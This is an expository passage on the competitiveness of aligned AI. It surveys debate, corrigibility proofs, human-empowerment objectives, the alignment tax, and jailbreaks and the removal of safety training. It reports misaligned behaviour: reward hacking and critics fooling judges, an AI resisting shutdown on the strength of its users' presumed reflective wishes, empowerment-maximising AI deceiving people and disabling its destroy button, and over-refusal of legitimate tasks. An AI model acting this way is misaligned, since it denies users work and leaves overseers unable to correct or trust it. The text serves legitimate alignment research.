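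Teaming people with AI doesn't reliably help either. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Some teams may well beat that average, but amplification requires the team to outperform its best member in every round.

Researchers have tested debate more thoroughly. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and human judges chose which of two statements was true. The judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards, which is still not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They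 did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer, which could be the wrong one.

AI judges gained less. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent with GPT-5.2 as the judge but fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance. These judges started with much higher scores, so they had less room to improve. The result is still a concern for amplification, which eventually leaves most of the judging to AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic puzzles and found similarly mixed results. A critic's arguments raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

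In the most direct test of competitiveness, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged which solutions earned a reward. Without debate, the stronger model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as *reward hacking*. Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, played by the same model, that earned rewards by convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers.

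Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap, and accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. That lasting accuracy matters most for tasks where nobody has the correct answers and developers can't tell when to stop training. But debate training was slower, and it worked only when critiques had a length limit. Without one, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

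Amplification depends on a long chain of such steps. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) modelled a chain in which trusted systems oversee a stronger one, which then helps oversee the next. It measured ability in Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, and estimated the chance of successful oversight when the final system was 400 points above the first overseer. A chess player with that advantage should score about ten points out of eleven. The estimate was 51.7 per cent for debate, but only between 9 and 14 per cent for the party game Mafia, a war game and a game involving hidden backdoors in code. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

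*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable-oversight protocols in production. So, as far as anyone has documented, the systems that Alder's AI would have to match became capable without them. The experiments give some reason to think oversight can improve training, but they don't show that it can keep up over many generations of AI.

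### The dispute over short-term preferences

Even if amplification works, someone has to decide which of a user's wishes the AI should serve. In the comments on Christiano's essay about strategy-stealing, Dai argued that respecting a user's short-term preferences conflicts with succeeding in the long run, because people make mistakes about how to reach their own goals. An AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that works out what the goals are and plans for them directly, and unaligned rivals will exploit the difference. For example, Alder's shareholders might not see the value of a strategic location or of a technology that takes ten years to develop.

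Christiano answered that the shareholders don't have to recognise each valuable resource. If they expect the resources Birch is gathering to prove more useful than those their own AI is gathering, they will want their AI to do as Birch does. Dai replied that someone playing chess against a superhuman program may know that it is taking up better positions without knowing what to move themselves. The player's only remedy is to hand every decision to a program of their own that plays to win and ignores their ideas about how to do so.

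Dai also suspected that Christiano used a narrow meaning of "short-term" when he argued for safety and a broad one when he argued for competitiveness. Christiano's earlier descriptions of act-based agents involved narrow wishes, such as fixing a particular bug, but he later said that he had in mind wishes such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". An AI can learn narrow wishes fairly safely, but it can't match Birch by serving only those. Serving the broad wish allows it to compete but requires planning that the user may be unable to follow.

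Christiano replied that the narrow methods were only steps in training, and that he had never expected them to exceed the overseer's abilities. He said the AI that people deploy would learn from a still smarter AI, whose judgement of resources would reflect everything an unaligned AI knows about them. He also said that corrigibility concerns *preferences-on-reflection*, meaning what a person would want after thinking well and being well informed. He argued that no other reading makes sense, because users often can't tell whether they are in control, so their wish to be in control can't refer to their own impression of it.

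Issa Rice, another commenter, was still confused and listed six things that "short" and "long" might mean. Christiano then went through the list.

| What differs | "Short" | "Long" | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The near future | The distant future | Short |
| Basis for choosing | How good the next action seems to people and their assistants | How well it serves a fixed goal | Short |
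| Reflection | What the user wants now | What the user would want after much thought | Long |
| Search | A limited search that misses surprising options | A search that finds them | A separate matter of how capable the AI is |
| Object of the wish | "Whatever the user wants", under that description | The particular things the user wants | A separate distinction |
| Understanding | The user can follow the AI's reasons | The user can check them with AI help | No commitment either way |

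Abram Demski objected that people enjoy junk food but avoid it because of its later effects, so an AI that served only their near-term wishes would give them junk food. Christiano explained that he meant wishes about the near future that already take later consequences into account, such as wishes for knowledge, control and resources.

The remaining disagreement was mainly about reflection. Rice pointed out that reflection changes people's minds, so an AI that serves the wishes a user would have after reflection will often displease the actual user. Christiano replied that he meant the user's "actual preferences". He considers idealised reflection the best available way to find them, but admits it could go wrong, for example by making the person selfish.

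Dai put more weight on understanding, because an AI that takes only actions its user can understand can't use a superhuman strategy. Christiano had described a similar dilemma to 80,000 Hours. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design without understanding it, or they can refuse and permanently give up many things the AI could do for them.

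Dai's last objection was that an AI may resist its user's physical attempts to shut it down if it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. This would violate the first condition Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible system. Christiano replied that serving someone's reflective preferences differs from being corrigible, and that people may want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a safeguard, even where they wouldn't choose it on reflection. Dai pointed out that an AI could also learn the wrong way to reflect, or start from a wrong model of the user. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and that this is where the approach is most likely to fail.

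Christiano answered the charge of shifting meanings better than he addressed the underlying conflict. An AI that serves what its user would want on reflection could compete without copying the user's mistakes, but its safety would then depend on its own judgement of what the user would want. An off switch exists partly to catch errors in that judgement. If the shareholders enforce obedience regardless, they regain that protection but will sometimes lose business because they gave a bad order.

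### A corrigible agent with proofs

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, worked out what enforced obedience could look like. He first proved that no AI that maximises a single stream of rewards can meet all the usual conditions for corrigibility in every environment where it could resist shutdown or tamper with its rewards. His agent therefore has five separate objectives, in order of priority:

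1. **Deference.** Propose an action and wait for approval.
2. **Switch access.** Keep the off switch working.
3. **Truthfulness.** Say nothing false.
4. **Low impact.** Avoid changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.
5. **The task.** Do the job, such as running a freight company.

Each objective *U*ᵢ has a weight *α*ᵢ, and the agent maximises *α*₁*U*₁ + … + *α*₅*U*₅. The gaps between the weights are large enough that the task can never outweigh the safety objectives. If *B* is the most that the task can gain or lose, one of the conditions is

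*α*₁ > *α*₃ + ½*α*₄ + *Bα*₅.

Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy all the conditions if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the impact penalty is either 0 or 1. Suppose Alder's AI could sign a lucrative contract without asking. Signing it would score at most −2, from −7 for acting alone, 4 for honesty and 1 for the task. Waiting for approval would score at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, so waiting is always better.

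Nayebi proved that in a single round, this agent's best policy is always to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and minimize its impact, and only then to pursue the task. If the agent makes errors in learning its objectives or in planning, the bound on its chance of breaking these rules grows in proportion to those errors.

An obedient agent can still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, the proposed action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the overseer approves everything. To show that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer is *vigilant*, meaning that they switch the agent off whenever the available information implies that shutdown would be better. This assumes away Dai's problem. If the shareholders can't evaluate a ten-year plan for dominating a shipping route, the proof doesn't guarantee that approving it will leave them better off.

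The results for many rounds need stronger conditions. The agent must discount the future steeply. In one version, a payoff loses more than two thirds of its value with each round of delay, so less than an eightieth is left after four rounds. That is very little for a company that has to plan years ahead. For a more patient agent, the designer has to cap the rewards so that later ones can't outweigh the safety objectives. The bound on failure also loosens quickly as rounds are added. If each round's payoff counts 0.3 times as much as the one before, the formula multiplies the agent's errors by about 73,000 over ten rounds. The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds requires the agent's worst expected result on the task to be at least as good as the best possible result of a single round.

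If an attacker might rewrite the agent, no general test can determine whether the altered version will ever break the rules. Nayebi proved this by showing that such a test could also decide whether any given program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. But an auditor can efficiently check whether an agent will break the rules within a limited number of steps.

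Nayebi doesn't measure how much task performance his agent gives up, but its order of priorities shows where the losses would occur. Alder's AI would wait for approval even if Birch took the contract in the meantime, and such delays could matter more as business speeds up. The low-impact objective could be a greater handicap. Nayebi lets designers choose which goals it protects, but if these include earning money or controlling ports, a large purchase counts as an impact even when it makes the shareholders richer. To gather influence for them, the AI would need to distinguish increases in its owners' power from increases in its own.

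## Training AI to increase human empowerment

An AI with a low-impact objective like Nayebi's avoids changing how much anyone can do. In another line of research, the AI's objective is to increase *human empowerment*, meaning people's ability to reach a wide range of goals. For Alder's shareholders, this sounds close to flexible influence. Their AI would only need a measure of how much they can do, without having to learn what they want or guess what they would want on reflection.

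### Control measured in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the standard measure in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, with a person's actions going in at one end and later states of the world coming out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel: the most information that the person's actions could carry about what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write it as

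*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*ₜ | *s*) = max [*H*(*S*ₜ | *s*) − *H*(*S*ₜ | *A*, *s*)].

Here *s* is the current state, *A* is a sequence of *t* actions and *S*ₜ is the state that follows them. *H* is uncertainty in bits, and the maximum is over all the probability distributions from which the person could draw their actions. The first term is large when many outcomes are possible. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, because that part is due to chance rather than the person's actions.

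A person stands in the second of four cells in a row, with a closed door between the second and third. They have two moves, and in each they can step left, step right or stay put. With the door closed, they can reach only two cells, so their empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If a robot opens the door, they can reach all four, and their empowerment rises to 2 bits. Opening another door into the third cell would add nothing, since they can already get there. If the floor were so slippery that they ended up in a random cell whatever they did, the uncertainty about their final cell would be 2 bits whether or not we knew their moves, so their empowerment would be zero.

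### Helping without knowing the goal

Du and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. A robot could move the blocks but didn't know which cell the person was trying to reach. With the person boxed in at the centre, a robot that maximised their empowerment got them to their goal in all 100 trials. A robot that tried to infer the goal also succeeded every time when it had two candidate cells and one was right. But its success rate fell to 55 per cent when the right cell wasn't among the candidates, and to 50 per cent when it considered every cell. Sometimes it put a block on the goal, and the person then waited next to the block, which gave the robot no further clues.

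The person took longer with the empowering robot, though, needing 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 with the other robot when its two candidate goals included the right one. Birch's AI always knows its own goal, so this delay is a small example of how keeping options open can be a disadvantage.

Du and colleagues also trained an assistant to help real people land a simulated spacecraft. Computing empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so they used a rough substitute, the variance of the craft's final states after random actions. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people landed it more often.

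*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) uses a related measure, the variety of states that another agent can reach. In its experiments, a helper agent learned to hold a door open for another agent that wanted an apple on the other side. But when the apple was at the end of a corridor and the helper looked only a short way ahead, it could learn to block the entrance, because a dead end offers few choices. An AI could similarly talk Alder's shareholders out of a long lease because it closes off options, even though the lease may be what they want.

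*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) replaced the maximum in the definition with the person's actual behaviour. The resulting measure, *effective empowerment*, is how much influence people's choices have, given how they actually choose. Someone who always walks to the same cell has no effective empowerment, even if every door is open. An AI can estimate effective empowerment from observed behaviour, which made the method practical in larger environments. It outperformed earlier methods in a harder version of the block grid and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

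Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, raising effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum on the average reward people obtain. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states and that people can eventually reach any state. Neither assumption fits the freight business very well. The shareholders care about some outcomes much more than others, and if Birch buys the only deep-water port and never sells, some states become permanently unreachable.

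### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) was the first to apply this approach to language models, in programming. It argues that people have little influence while they type predictable text, so an assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

Their method, Empower, needs only existing programs and no human ratings. It picks a random point in a program and looks at the text that follows. A language model estimates how likely each possible continuation is, and the assistant trains on the longest one for which

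−log₂ *π*(continuation | program so far) < *η*.

The assistant ends its continuation before the continuation's probability falls below a limit. This limit is about 80 per cent when *η* = 0.32 and about 6 per cent when *η* = 4, so the assistant writes more at the higher value.

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with another language model acting as the programmer. This simulated programmer solved nearly three times as large a share of difficult coding problems with Empower as with a conventionally fine-tuned assistant. Then 18 people spent 15 minutes with Empower and 15 minutes with an untrained model that made suggestions of limited length, and 78 per cent preferred Empower. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower.

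However, Empower made only about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other model, and its suggestions were about half as long. By these figures, people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other model, so the assistant they preferred probably wrote less of their code. This is a good result for people who want to stay in charge of a program, but it is less encouraging for a company whose rival lets AI work without stopping for human decisions. All the tests also used competitive programming problems, which have clear statements and short solutions.

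### Counting the goals people can reach

Channel capacity measures how strongly actions affect the world, but not whether people can use that effect to get anything they might want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count attainable goals instead. For each possible goal *g*, their AI estimates the probability *V*ₕ(*s*, *g*) that person *h* would achieve it, allowing for the person's mistakes, habits and limited information. The person's power in bits is

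*W*ₕ(*s*) = log₂ Σ *V*ₕ(*s*, *g*)^*ζ*, summed over all goals *g*.

Someone who can achieve any one of four goals for certain has 2 bits. Setting *ζ* above 1 favours reliability. With *ζ* = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, is worth 0 bits.

The AI then combines everyone's power into a single score for the current state:

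*U*(*s*) = −(Σ 2^(−*ξW*ₕ(*s*)))^*η*, summed over all people *h*.

It tries to maximize the discounted sum of these scores over time. Suppose that *ξ* and *η* are both 1 and Alder has two shareholders. If each has 2 bits, the score is −(¼ + ¼) = −0.5. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total is the same but the score is −(1/16 + 1), or about −1.06. The AI therefore prefers the equal split. Setting *η* above 1 similarly discourages it from trading people's power at one time for power at another.

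Heitzig and Potham tried this in a grid world with one robot and one person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then get out of the way.

A successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives a revised version of the formulas from explicit principles. One of them is that adding an all-powerful person to the population should leave the score unchanged. According to the paper, a robot maximising channel capacity would offer people as many options as possible, while one using the new measure would stop before the choice became overwhelming. The paper contains no experiments and leaves methods for large environments to later work.

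### Helping one person at another's expense

A personal assistant that empowers its user may harm other people nearby. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this by placing a user, a bystander and an assistant in 25-cell grids with walls and movable boxes. The assistant was trained either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

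| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no goal of harming the bystander. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant did not move the box because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user.

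More capable assistants weren't always worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowering assistant had less reason to do so, since its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed the bystander would move randomly. But the random assistant used for comparison presumably sometimes froze the bystander too, which would make the 27 per cent look better than it should.

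Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective in 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander gained in 52 per cent of them, with no significant effect in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. Alder would face the same trade-off. Its AI may block ports and contracts that other people need if it considers only the shareholders' empowerment, but considering everybody's equally will mean spending some of Alder's resources on outsiders, which Birch doesn't have to do.

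Heitzig and Potham's formulas don't remove this conflict. In 2025 they chose *ξ* = 1 so that the AI would never take away someone's last choice between two options (1 bit) to give another person more. If two people have 1 bit each, the score is −1, and if one of them drops to zero, it falls below −1 however much the other gains. But their 2026 paper proves that this protection holds only against gains by up to 2^*ξ* − 1 other people, which is one person when *ξ* = 1. If three people have 1 bit each, the AI could raise the score from −1.5 to nearly −1 by making two of them immensely powerful and leaving the third with nothing.

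Protecting each of a thousand shareholders from the other 999 would take a *ξ* of about 10, and protecting each of eight billion people from all the others would take about 33. At *ξ* = 10, someone with one more bit of power than the worst-off person counts about a thousandth as much, so the AI would work almost entirely for whoever had the least power. Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But investors who could choose another AI would be unlikely to choose this one.

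### Raising the score in the wrong way

An AI can sometimes increase this measure by deceiving people. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people must each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a three-quarters chance of reaching their goal. If only one does, the cooperator has a one-third chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a one-sixth chance. Someone who expects the other to refuse will therefore cooperate, so if the AI convinces each person that the other will refuse, both cooperate. With *ζ* = 2 and the other parameters set to 1, the measure is about −3.6 when the AI deceives them this way, and −10 when they have correct beliefs and only one cooperates.

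The AI can also gain more power than the people it is helping. Suppose it opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on some of the switches, but only the AI can read most of them. It gives people the switches they can read, keeps the others, and moves on to the next box, because handing over switches that people can't use would delay their next gain. Similarly, Alder's AI could give the shareholders every research result they could use and still end up holding most of the know-how.

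Such an AI isn't reliably corrigible either. In most versions of the model, it allows people to pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because without its help they would permanently lose power. If it thinks its help is valuable enough, it may disable the pause button too.

Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects occur only when they increase total human power as the AI measures it, so it isn't clear that they are bad. This reply is least convincing for the destroy button, since people would want to press it precisely when they had stopped trusting the AI's measurements. They also warn that an AI might learn a convenient but false model of the world in which people have more power than they do, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach.

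Their main safeguard is *soft maximisation*, in which the AI chooses better actions more often but not always. This limits the damage when the measure is wrong, but it also reduces performance. With the setting they used for the grid world, if one of two actions has an expected long-run score 10 per cent worse than the other, the AI picks the worse one about 38 per cent of the time. A rival like Birch could take the better action every time.

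Training AI on what users like could disempower them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. An AI trained to please Alder's shareholders, for example, might leave them less able to run the company. Training on a measure of empowerment avoids relying on those ratings, but someone still has to decide which goals to count and how far into the future to measure it.

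### Gathering resources and facing a rival

To compete with Birch, Alder's AI has to collect money, ships and know-how, not just open doors. There is some evidence that maximising empowerment leads to this behaviour. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the empowerment of a state as the number of skills an agent can carry out from there, and trains agents to reach states where that number is high. In Crafter, a survival game, the agents learned to build a house. The approach also produced behaviour that theory had predicted but that was rare in earlier experiments, such as gathering resources and staying alive.

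These agents were increasing their own empowerment, not a person's. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant this way would create a general power-seeking agent. Ji's method is therefore at least as useful for building Birch's AI as for building Alder's. Developers could presumably apply it to a person's skills instead, but the published tests of human empowerment mostly involve small grids, simple games and code completion. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) extended the measurement to language-model agents, but it also measures the agents' own power over their surroundings. Ellis and colleagues report that its results closely tracked how well the agents did their tasks.

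In theory, Heitzig and Potham's measure does reward collecting resources for people. In one of their models, many features of the world are decided by coin toss unless somebody pays to set them, so each unit of money buys its owner more control. The AI also counts people's future power, so it would have a reason to resist Birch if it expected Birch's growth to leave the shareholders with fewer options later.

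But it would be an extremely cautious competitor. For a single shareholder with 10 bits of power, and with *ξ* and *η* again set to 1, the current score is −1/1024, and losing everything would lower it to −1. The AI would therefore turn down any venture with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, however large the possible gain. If Birch cares only about its expected number of ships, it will take many of those ventures. Some companies like Birch would go bankrupt, so caution could prove the better strategy in the end, but Alder could also fall far behind a rival whose gambles succeeded.

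An attacker can also use the measure. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes a video-game opponent that chooses its moves to increase its own empowerment and reduce the player's. Birch's AI could do the same to Alder's shareholders.

The closest experiment to a contest with rivals is a game of tag from Franzmeyer and colleagues. Adversaries first learned to chase a leader, and the leader learned to escape. Three helpers then joined, rewarded mainly for the variety of the leader's next moves. The helpers learned to shield the leader better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward, possibly because they got feedback at every step rather than only when an adversary caught the leader.

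The helpers had large advantages, though. The adversaries had stopped learning before the helpers arrived, so they couldn't adapt, and they couldn't see the helpers. Neither side could accumulate anything. None of these experiments tests an empowering AI against an equally capable rival that can learn, build up resources and keep them for itself. Crafter would be a natural environment for this test, with one agent increasing its own empowerment, another increasing a person's, and both needing the same wood and stone.

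## How much alignment costs

Most of the designs so far limit what Alder's AI does. It waits for approval, stops where a person has a choice to make, or turns down risky ventures. The alignment tax is the total loss from all such limits. As in LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, it includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money.

According to Wiktionary, Christiano used the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to Yudkowsky. In *AI alignment landscape*, his breakdown of the field, the tax applies to alignment but not to competence. It therefore includes a contract that Alder's AI loses because it asks the shareholders first, but not one it loses because it knows too little about tides.

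At one extreme, the alignment tax is zero and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other, alignment is impossible, which LessWrong's *What is an alignment tax* describes as an aligned system that would take forever to develop, need infinite computing power or be completely useless. Christiano distinguishes two responses to a tax between these extremes. One is to get developers to accept the tax, which the EA Forum's entry on the subject divides into persuading individual developers and helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, either by advancing algorithms that are already easier to align or by finding ways to align the ones developers already use.

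### What the tax consists of

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he led the safety team at OpenAI, separates the cost of developing an aligned system, the delay before its release and any loss of performance. His examples come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. He guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. Aligning a model ten times larger would have taken about the same effort, so this part of the tax could shrink as a share of the total, as Christiano's standard of competitiveness requires. Leike still expected developers to spend more on aligning larger models, because more is at stake. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and later fell to about three, since OpenAI could reuse much of the data and code.

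Leike suggested measuring an aligned model's lost performance as the percentage of extra computation it needs to answer as well as its unaligned counterpart. This percentage is the alignment tax. A model that always has to produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 per cent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent, but only three of the four answers are extra, so 30 per cent would be more consistent.

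However, extra computation can't make up for a refusal. If Alder's AI declines a legitimate shipment because the cargo sounds dangerous, the customer gets nothing, no matter how much computation the AI uses. Refused tasks therefore need to be counted separately.

How much tax a developer can bear depends on what the system is for. Leike thought that even 10 per cent might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch to another model. He was much less worried about AI that does alignment research, because it doesn't have to win customers. If the research needed for each new generation of AI cost 1 per cent as much as developing that generation, a tax of 1,000 per cent would raise this to only 11 per cent. But this calculation fails if each generation is harder to align than the last, because the taxes then compound. Delay would still matter, since alignment research has to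 keep pace with the systems it is meant for.

### From translation scores to reasoning

Researchers first measured the alignment tax of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI found that this training made the first InstructGPT worse at some question-answering and translation tests, and mostly fixed the problem by mixing in some of the original training text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar losses in a study by Lin and colleagues. They got the best results by merging the models from before and after the training, though a small loss remained.

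Losses were larger in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had already trained to reason. They trained it further for five rounds on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One set of responses, SafeChain, included long reasoning, while the other, DirectRefusal, had a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. They then tested the models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

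| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal removed almost all of the model's harmful answers but left it worse at reasoning than it had been before it was trained to reason. The safety training took only ten minutes on eight processors, or fifteen with SafeChain. A developer can therefore spend almost nothing on safety training and still end up with a less capable model.

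Results with two other reasoning models were uneven. With SafeChain, a DeepSeek model lost only one point on the science questions, but the share of its answers that were harmful fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. LIMO32B lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable for models trained in this order. Supervised training on 1,000 examples is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and researchers have since found methods that reduce capability less. Some freeze the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning, according to the review in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). With the method in *SafeEvo* (2026), the largest loss on three tests of general ability was 1.44 points, and some scores rose. The method's developers reported these figures,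 and their tests were easier than those Huang and colleagues used. Still, the results support the view in the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other.

Refusals have also become less of a problem. The XSTest collection includes harmless requests that look unsafe. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), most existing training methods made models comply with fewer of these requests, while a newer method kept compliance at 88.8 per cent. That still leaves about one in nine refused, though ordinary customers would presumably make fewer such requests. The drawbacks of safety training may also affect some customers more than others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) examines how they differ between languages in large open models from four families.

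### The price of readable reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a *chain of thought* before it answers, and overseers can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Longer reasoning costs more to run, so developers have an incentive to train models to write less, and the shorter text may leave out information that overseers need.

To measure this trade-off, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, to reason more briefly. They had another model rate how complete and readable its reasoning was, from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then trained this briefer model further, rewarding reasoning that revealed more about the answer that followed.

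This second round recovered 56 per cent of the lost rating and kept 80 per cent of the savings. If the original reasoning had taken 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the short version 600, the repaired version would have taken about 680. In competition mathematics, the model recovered only 23.6 per cent of the lost rating and kept 72.5 per cent of the savings. Shortening the reasoning less to begin with might have worked about as well.

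For Alder, the results suggest that readable reasoning adds a moderate running cost and that training can reduce it. But a high rating only means that the written reasoning is clear and sufficient to reach the answer, and the model may have reached it in some other way.

### Alignment before the safety training

Developers usually align a model after it has learned from an enormous amount of text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether the text itself could help align the model. The internet has many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model may learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave.

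Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, which is small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary text. About 1 per cent of another model's training text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts well. The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The misaligned action always offered something useful for many goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown.

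The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9 per cent of the time. On questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent. Removing most text about AI lowered the ordinary model's rate only to 31 per cent. After the usual later training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with the added documents.

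The added documents lowered the average score on seven tests of ability from 49 to 45 per cent. When Tice and colleagues added them only near the end of training, the average was 47 per cent and most of the benefit remained. The loss varied between tests. On a test of physical common sense, the score fell from 66 to 55 per cent when the documents were present throughout training. Each training run was too expensive to repeat many times, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

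If these results held for much larger models, Alder could greatly improve its system's alignment with very little extra work and lose only a few points of performance. But the test measured which of two answers a model chose, and the documents contained many examples of AI systems choosing the right one. The results may not carry over to running a freight company for a year, which involves many decisions that nobody has labelled as tests of alignment.

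### What it costs to remove safety training

Birch's owners could also start from an aligned model and try to make it unaligned, but this may make it less capable. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026), removing safety training lowered general performance by an average of 13.4 per cent with one method and 2.2 per cent with another. Bypassing a model's safeguards without retraining it can also make its answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found losses of up to 91 per cent.

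This protection appears to be weakening. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) compared five Claude models and found that jailbreaks reduced performance less in the more capable ones. The most capable, Opus 4.6, lost very little in nearly all cases when it could think for as long as possible. Larger losses tended to persist on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning and in preliminary tests of models working as agents. The study covered only one family of models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Even so, Alder shouldn't count on Birch losing much capability this way, and a system unaligned from the start would lose none.

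### Whether the tax can be negative

Researchers often treat zero as the lowest possible alignment tax. For example, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the fall in a model's score after safety training, and counts a rise as zero tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a September 2024 essay, disputes that zero is the best case. If alignment makes a system more useful, developers have a commercial reason to pursue it.

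*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* developed this argument in early 2025. It compares alignment to solar power, which was once expensive and is now often the cheapest option. Customers want systems that reliably do what they ask, and the leading developers all adopted training from human feedback because it made their products better. The essay lists ten more techniques with similar benefits. In one, a model became better at mathematics after about 50,000 examples by learning to criticise wrong solutions instead of copying right ones. The essay comes from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research and was asking for government support for such work, so it had a financial interest in the conclusion.

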